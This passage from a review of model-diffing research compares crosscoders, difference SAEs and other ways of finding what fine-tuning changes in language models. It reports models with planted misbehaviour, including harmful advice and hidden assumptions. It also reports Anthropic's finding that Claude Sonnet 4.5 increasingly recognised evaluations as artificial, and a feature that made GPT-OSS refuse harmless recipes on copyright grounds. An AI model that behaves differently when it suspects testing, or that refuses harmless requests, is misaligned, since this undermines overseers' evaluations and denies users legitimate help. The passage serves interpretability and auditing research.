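The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. It covered the full replies and, separately, their second to tenth tokens, where the divergence was more than three times as large. The researchers took the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They ranked each set and compared the top half with the bottom half.

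The norm ranking worked for the BatchTopK crosscoder. On the nine early tokens, the top half of its features cut the divergence by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent. The ranking failed for the L1 crosscoder, where the two halves did equally well over full replies and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's top half on the early tokens.

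The comparison is slightly unfair to the L1 ranking. All of its features had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, whereas only 134 of the BatchTopK features did, so the BatchTopK ranking covered a much wider range of norms. Still, Latent Scaling could separate the important L1 features from the rest, so there were real differences within the set that the norms did not reflect. The L1 penalty had mislabelled the features without losing much of the information they captured. Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction cut the divergence by 59 percent over full replies and 78 percent on the early tokens, almost identically for L1 and BatchTopK.

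### What the surviving features represent

The artifacts also help explain why so many exclusive features were hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, write an explanation of each feature from passages where it fires. They then scored how well the explanation distinguished new passages where the feature fires from similar ones where it does not. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than the others. The least affected scored about as well as the BatchTopK features, whose scores varied little with their ratios.

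Error ratios in the L1 crosscoder also rose steeply with how often a feature fired (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. Some of the frequent, confusing features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition for space may therefore have been shrunken shared features. Competition probably still contributes, since exclusive features often fire more than shared ones under BatchTopK too.

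Many of the chat-only BatchTopK features have a narrow, recognisable meaning. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a remark about disliking French people. Another fires on the remark but not on the requests, and seems to represent stereotyping. Others fire when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or asks for information the model can't have. The feature for unavailable information fires on a question about the current price of gold but not on one about what determines the price.

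The researchers tested the two refusal features by adding each to the chat model's activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, Gemma replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotyping feature, at five times its maximum strength, it warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss cheese-making. The test used only one prompt, but it is better evidence of what the features do than the passages that activate them.

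About 40 percent of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's special tokens, and 67 percent have at least a third of their activity there. Minder and colleagues therefore tried another patch, which used the chat model's real activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This reduced the divergence as much as, or slightly more than, adding the top half of the features had. Much of the difference in the chat model's behavior seems to come from its activations at these few positions.

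### Could decoupling explain Anthropic's matching features?

Latent Decoupling could account for some of the symmetry in Anthropic's crosscoders, where the two models had about the same number of exclusive features. This is an inference, since Minder and colleagues did not test those crosscoders. Decoupling creates pairs of exclusive features, one for each model, with much the same meaning, which is the pattern Anthropic saw. In Anthropic's toy model, the matching features came from concepts that the two models rarely used on the same tokens. Under the L1 penalty, even a concept that they usually share can become a pair, as in the 100-token example, which means many more concepts could contribute to the symmetry. Anthropic's remedy kept the summed penalty on all the ordinary features, which would explain why the symmetry remained.

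The Gemma results are a reason to doubt that decoupling explains everything. With the same kind of penalty, Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones, and only 109 close pairs. Shrinkage need not affect both models equally. Gemma's chat model tends to represent shared concepts with larger norms than the base model does, so the penalty may remove base vectors more often than chat vectors. A count of exclusive features with matching directions in Anthropic's own crosscoders would help to settle the question, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not report it.

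### Limits of the corrected method

The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used a single middle layer of a much smaller model. Minder and colleagues expect the two artifacts to appear in larger models because the artifacts follow from the loss, but they don't claim the same for the features' meaning or influence. They also left the base-only and shared features largely unexamined. The shared features may deserve a closer look, because 90 percent of them had closely aligned decoder vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.9) in the L1 crosscoder, but only 61 percent did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This difference seems to somewhat weaken Anthropic's finding that fine-tuning leaves most directions unchanged.

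Both crosscoders also failed to capture much of the chat model's behaviour. Patching in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that the crosscoder had missed, reduced the divergence over full replies slightly more than patching in the reconstruction did. The reconstruction did much better on the early tokens, so crosscoders seem to capture how a reply begins better than how it continues. Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK are also still biased towards shared features, which led the researchers to try simpler methods, including SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

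A feature can pass every test without representing a concept that fine-tuning created. In the decoupling example, the correct three-feature description includes a chat-only feature for the 20 tokens where only the chat model uses the concept. That feature would pass both ratio tests because the base model doesn't use the concept on those tokens. But the base model does use the same concept elsewhere, and represents it in the same direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new contexts. Gemma's refusal features might be either kind. Reuse is a real possibility, because the tied crosscoder gave evidence that the base model already had concepts for refusals and disclaimers.

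## Do corrected crosscoders beat other ways of comparing models?

No study has shown that corrected crosscoders beat other ways of comparing models, and the most direct test so far went against them. Clément Dumas, Julian Minder and Neel Nanda, three of the researchers who had proposed BatchTopK as the correction, ran that test. In June 2025, they wrote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing. BatchTopK had removed most of the false chat-only features, but features still compete for places in the dictionary, which favours shared features and may leave out subtler differences.

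They first trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to pick out the features that were nearly absent from the base model. This found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder had, and they fired about as often as the shared ones. But most of the SAE's features describe things that fine-tuning didn't change. The method also tends to miss old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. The SAE has one feature for the concept in all contexts, and since the base model has the concept in some of them, the feature looks shared.

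### Training on the difference

Their other alternative was to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an SAE on the result:

$$\Delta(x) = a^{\text{chat}}(x) - a^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \Big\|\Delta(x) - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i - b\Big\|^2$$

Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out before training starts, so shared features no longer compete for places.

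A crosscoder's loss gives much less weight to the difference between the two models' activations than a difference SAE's loss does. Suppose the difference has a tenth of the variance of the activations themselves. A crosscoder that reconstructed both activations as their midpoint would miss the difference entirely, but its error in each model would be only half the difference. Because the loss squares the error, that is a quarter of a tenth, or 2.5 percent, of each model's variance. A difference SAE that missed the difference entirely would have an error of 100 percent of the variance it was trained to reconstruct.

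The three researchers compared the methods with the patching test from the artifact study, adding each method's estimate of the difference to the base activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error term each closed about 60 percent of the gap in KL divergence. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 percent and its error 30 percent. Each method's two figures can add up to more than 100 percent because the later layers are not linear, and either part alone may be enough to close most of the gap.

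The difference SAE's lead was wider when they added only the features that Latent Scaling marked as strongly or moderately chat-specific. It closed about 40 to 60 percent of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed roughly 10 to 20 percent. The difference SAE had many more chat-specific features, which might have explained its lead, so they trained a version with only 2,304 features, 1/32 as many as the crosscoder. This smaller version still closed 82 percent of the gap with all its features, and 37 or 55 percent with only the chat-specific ones, depending on the cutoff.

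That control makes dictionary size an unlikely explanation. But the test suits the difference SAE, because patching adds an estimate of the difference, which this SAE learns to produce. A good score also doesn't mean that the individual features are the right ones. The researchers found them highly interpretable, but had no list of what chat training had changed to check them against. Like a crosscoder, a difference SAE can't by itself tell a new concept from an old one that has become active in a new place.

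Subtraction also requires the two activations to have the same length and their directions to mean roughly the same thing. This is reasonable to assume for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two models trained separately. Crosscoders don't require either, and one of the redesigns makes use of this.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong was a fellow there. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A uses only A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so its decoder vector for B is exactly zero throughout training and B's reconstruction error never affects it. Citing the artifact study, they used BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty in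 Anthropic's original design.

Jiralerspong and Bricken built a toy model of shared and exclusive concepts, and randomly transformed one model's activations to imitate the mismatch between two architectures. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually produced more false positives too, with some reserved features representing shared concepts and others matching no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm that someone can check later.

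The design also changes what "exclusive" means. In a standard crosscoder, training determines which features have a decoder norm near zero for one of the models. In this design, the researchers choose how many features to reserve as exclusive, 5 percent of 131,072 in the main runs. Neither the norms nor the number of exclusive features is therefore evidence that the models differ, and that evidence has to come from outside the crosscoder.

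They devised an exclusivity score for this and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. Then they steered the models by adding the original vector to one and the translated vector to the other, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over at all.

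Scores for the reserved features clustered at 5. The standard crosscoder's most one-sided features had some high scores but also many 1s, while shared features scored about the same under either design. But the standard crosscoder's 500 most Llama-leaning features were not very exclusive, with an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, below the 0.95 cutoff in Anthropic's February 2025 note. A high score can also mean that the linear map translated that direction badly, and Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy.

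The steering results are easier to interpret. One Qwen feature controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama feature controlled assertions of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The standard crosscoder found only one version of the party-alignment feature, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

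Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological features, but not the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted text but mostly made it up.

These are the best cases from a large set. Most of the features in the reserved partitions did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. The party-alignment feature appeared in all three runs of the main design, but the American one appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. They also claim only that the models differ in representation. Llama may well have learned the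 party's positions, but it has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Their early attempts on pairs of base and fine-tuned models ran into mirror features, so the design does not yet replace the crosscoder in its original use.

Chaudhari and colleagues also had difficulty with separately trained models. Their standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they concluded that it overestimates what the models have in common. That doesn't quite follow, because we would expect unrelated directions in separately trained models. But even their best version did not produce the three clear clusters of decoder norms found with base and chat pairs, so any cutoff between shared and exclusive features was partly arbitrary.

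### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one restricted kind of text, is hard for crosscoders for the opposite reason. The models are almost identical, and the few features that differ add little to the total error. The redesign in *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ and adds a second loss, which only those features can reduce:

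$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of shared features and "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. In effect, this puts a difference SAE inside a crosscoder. The training text also includes 200,000 general prompts with replies, and each model generated half of the replies. Both models process all of this text, so the data contain many passages where fine-tuning is likely to matter.

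The designers tested it on ten models with known training. Six had been trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, which made them misbehave in other areas too. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and the last had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the designers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norm and checked them by steering and by reading the passages where the features fired. They counted a model as a success if at least one of the three features matched its training.

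By this count, the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four. (For a second BatchTopK setting, the paper gives a total of four but names five.) So the paper's claim that earlier crosscoders consistently fail under narrow fine-tuning is stronger than its results support. The paper also calls these failures false positives, but they are misses.

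Some of the ten successes were weaker than others. Steering with the cat feature had little effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it brought out affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. A separate check for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass because identical models have no differences to explain. Comparing a model with a copy given harmless extra training would have been a harder test.

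Adding the main feature from the harmful-advice models to the base model made it misbehave too. The designers take this to mean that the base model already had the capability and fine-tuning activated it. If they are right, a feature can have a much larger decoder norm for the fine-tuned model and still rely on a capability that predates fine-tuning.

The paper also compares the method with the Activation Difference Lens, a method without a dictionary that Minder and other colleagues introduced in 2025. It translates the difference between two models' activations into words, for example by finding which next tokens the difference makes more likely. A language-model agent reads the output, guesses what the fine-tuning was about and questions the model to refine the guess. For the Delta-Crosscoder, a language model had to infer the training from only five passages where a feature fired and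 two steered replies.

On a five-point scale, the Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, and both got full marks on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. These results show only rough parity, because the comparison used the Activation Difference Lens's best published score for each task instead of rerunning it. That favours the Activation Difference Lens, but the graders in the two studies worked from different evidence. The Delta-Crosscoder needs no interactive questioning, but training it takes about 200 million tokens for each pair of models.

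### Asking a language model to read the replies

Finding some differences between models may not require access to their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that use only the models' replies. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between two models' replies to the same prompt, a program groups the recurring ones, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes both sets of replies, and the features whose frequency differs most become the hypotheses.

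Neither method is a crosscoder, and the SAE doesn't use the activations of the models being compared. The study therefore can't show that plain language models beat crosscoders, although its title might suggest something similar.

Kempf and colleagues gave each pair of models 1,000 real user prompts and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 others. The plain method and the SAE method were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. The plain method described behaviour more broadly, while the SAE method often pointed to particular tokens. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain method identified greater use of tables, and the SAE method identified greater use of the characters that draw them.

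One test model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the same kind of model that the Delta-Crosscoder's designers used. Both output-only methods found the harmful advice, although it appeared in only a few percent of replies. Finding it with a crosscoder therefore doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary.

The other test model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed in the model's replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. A crosscoder or a difference SAE should have an advantage in cases like this, but they did not try either on this model.

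### What Anthropic used on its own models

Jiralerspong and Bricken mention Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a recent use of model diffing. That assessment used a single SAE rather than a crosscoder. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It checked that the SAE worked about as well on other snapshots, then looked for the features whose average strength changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. This is close to the alternative Lindsey and colleagues described in the original crosscoder note.

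Several features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised such tests as artificial. Anthropic then suppressed these features and other directions related to the same idea. Suppressing some of them raised misaligned actions from none to as many as 8 or 9 percent of 100 test prompts, while suppressing ten random features caused none. So a simple comparison with one SAE led Anthropic to features that affect behaviour.

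The same approach had failed on Gemma. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found that the features of a base-model SAE that were stronger in the chat model were not interpretable. The suggested reasons were that the chat template may have interfered or that the base and chat models may differ too much. Anthropic's result is consistent with both. Anthropic compared two stages of post-training, which presumably differ less, and on random chat prompts the features that grew most were largely about chat formatting. The informative features appeared on prompts chosen to test a particular kind of behaviour.

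The card also describes a method that doesn't use a dictionary. It exaggerates the change in the model's output scores between an older and a newer version, then samples text from the result. The exaggerated model more often commented on being tested and was blunter with users.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again ranked SAE features by how much they changed during post-training, under the heading "unsupervised model diffing". On a test of deception, features for prompt injection grew (prompt injection is text slipped into the input to override the model's instructions). Anthropic said the significance of some other trends was unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on white-box model diffing, and its abstract lists SAE features among the interpretability methods but doesn't mention crosscoders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview,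 from April, has no section named for diffing, but part of its white-box analysis covers how post-training affected forbidden actions.

A single SAE is more convenient than a crosscoder for comparing many model snapshots, because it can be applied to each new one without further training. So the fact that Anthropic used an SAE for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 isn't evidence that it tested crosscoders for this and found them worse.

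### Tracking features through pretraining

Crosscoders may be better suited to questions that don't depend on whether a feature is strictly exclusive to one model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 32 snapshots from the pretraining of two Pythia models, open models with public training histories. Each feature has a decoder norm for every snapshot, so the norms show when it forms and fades. Most features began to form around training step 1,000, when feature directions also turned by nearly 90 degrees. With a separate SAE for each snapshot, someone would have had to match features across that turn. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that continue a repeated pattern mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. The loss still penalises the norm at every snapshot, so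 shrinkage could make a weak feature seem to start later than it did. That error is less serious than in a model diff, where shrinkage can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Ge and colleagues also checked the norms against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

### Comparisons nobody has run

The most obvious missing comparison is between the Delta-Crosscoder and a plain difference SAE, which is simpler and also learns from the difference between the two models' activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses only other crosscoders as dictionary baselines. It also states that Dedicated Feature Crosscoders do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning, but it does not include one as a baseline, even though Jiralerspong worked on both designs.

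The published scores don't show which method is better, because each team chose a measure close to what its own method was built to do. The difference SAE did well at reproducing a difference in outputs, the dedicated design at producing features that don't transfer, and the Delta-Crosscoder at putting a planted behaviour among its top three features. A method could do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, a difference SAE could close most of the KL gap by capturing how chat models handle template tokens, which would be little help to someone looking for a hidden preference.

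Models with planted behaviours are the best available common test, and the 2025 post's three researchers were building a toolkit to run different methods on them. But training can change more than the planted behaviour. The Qwen model trained on risky financial advice also wrote much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens against the original's 496. Of Kempf's two methods, only the plain language-model one reported this. If a crosscoder had a feature for short replies, a test that looked only for financial advice would count it as a mistake.
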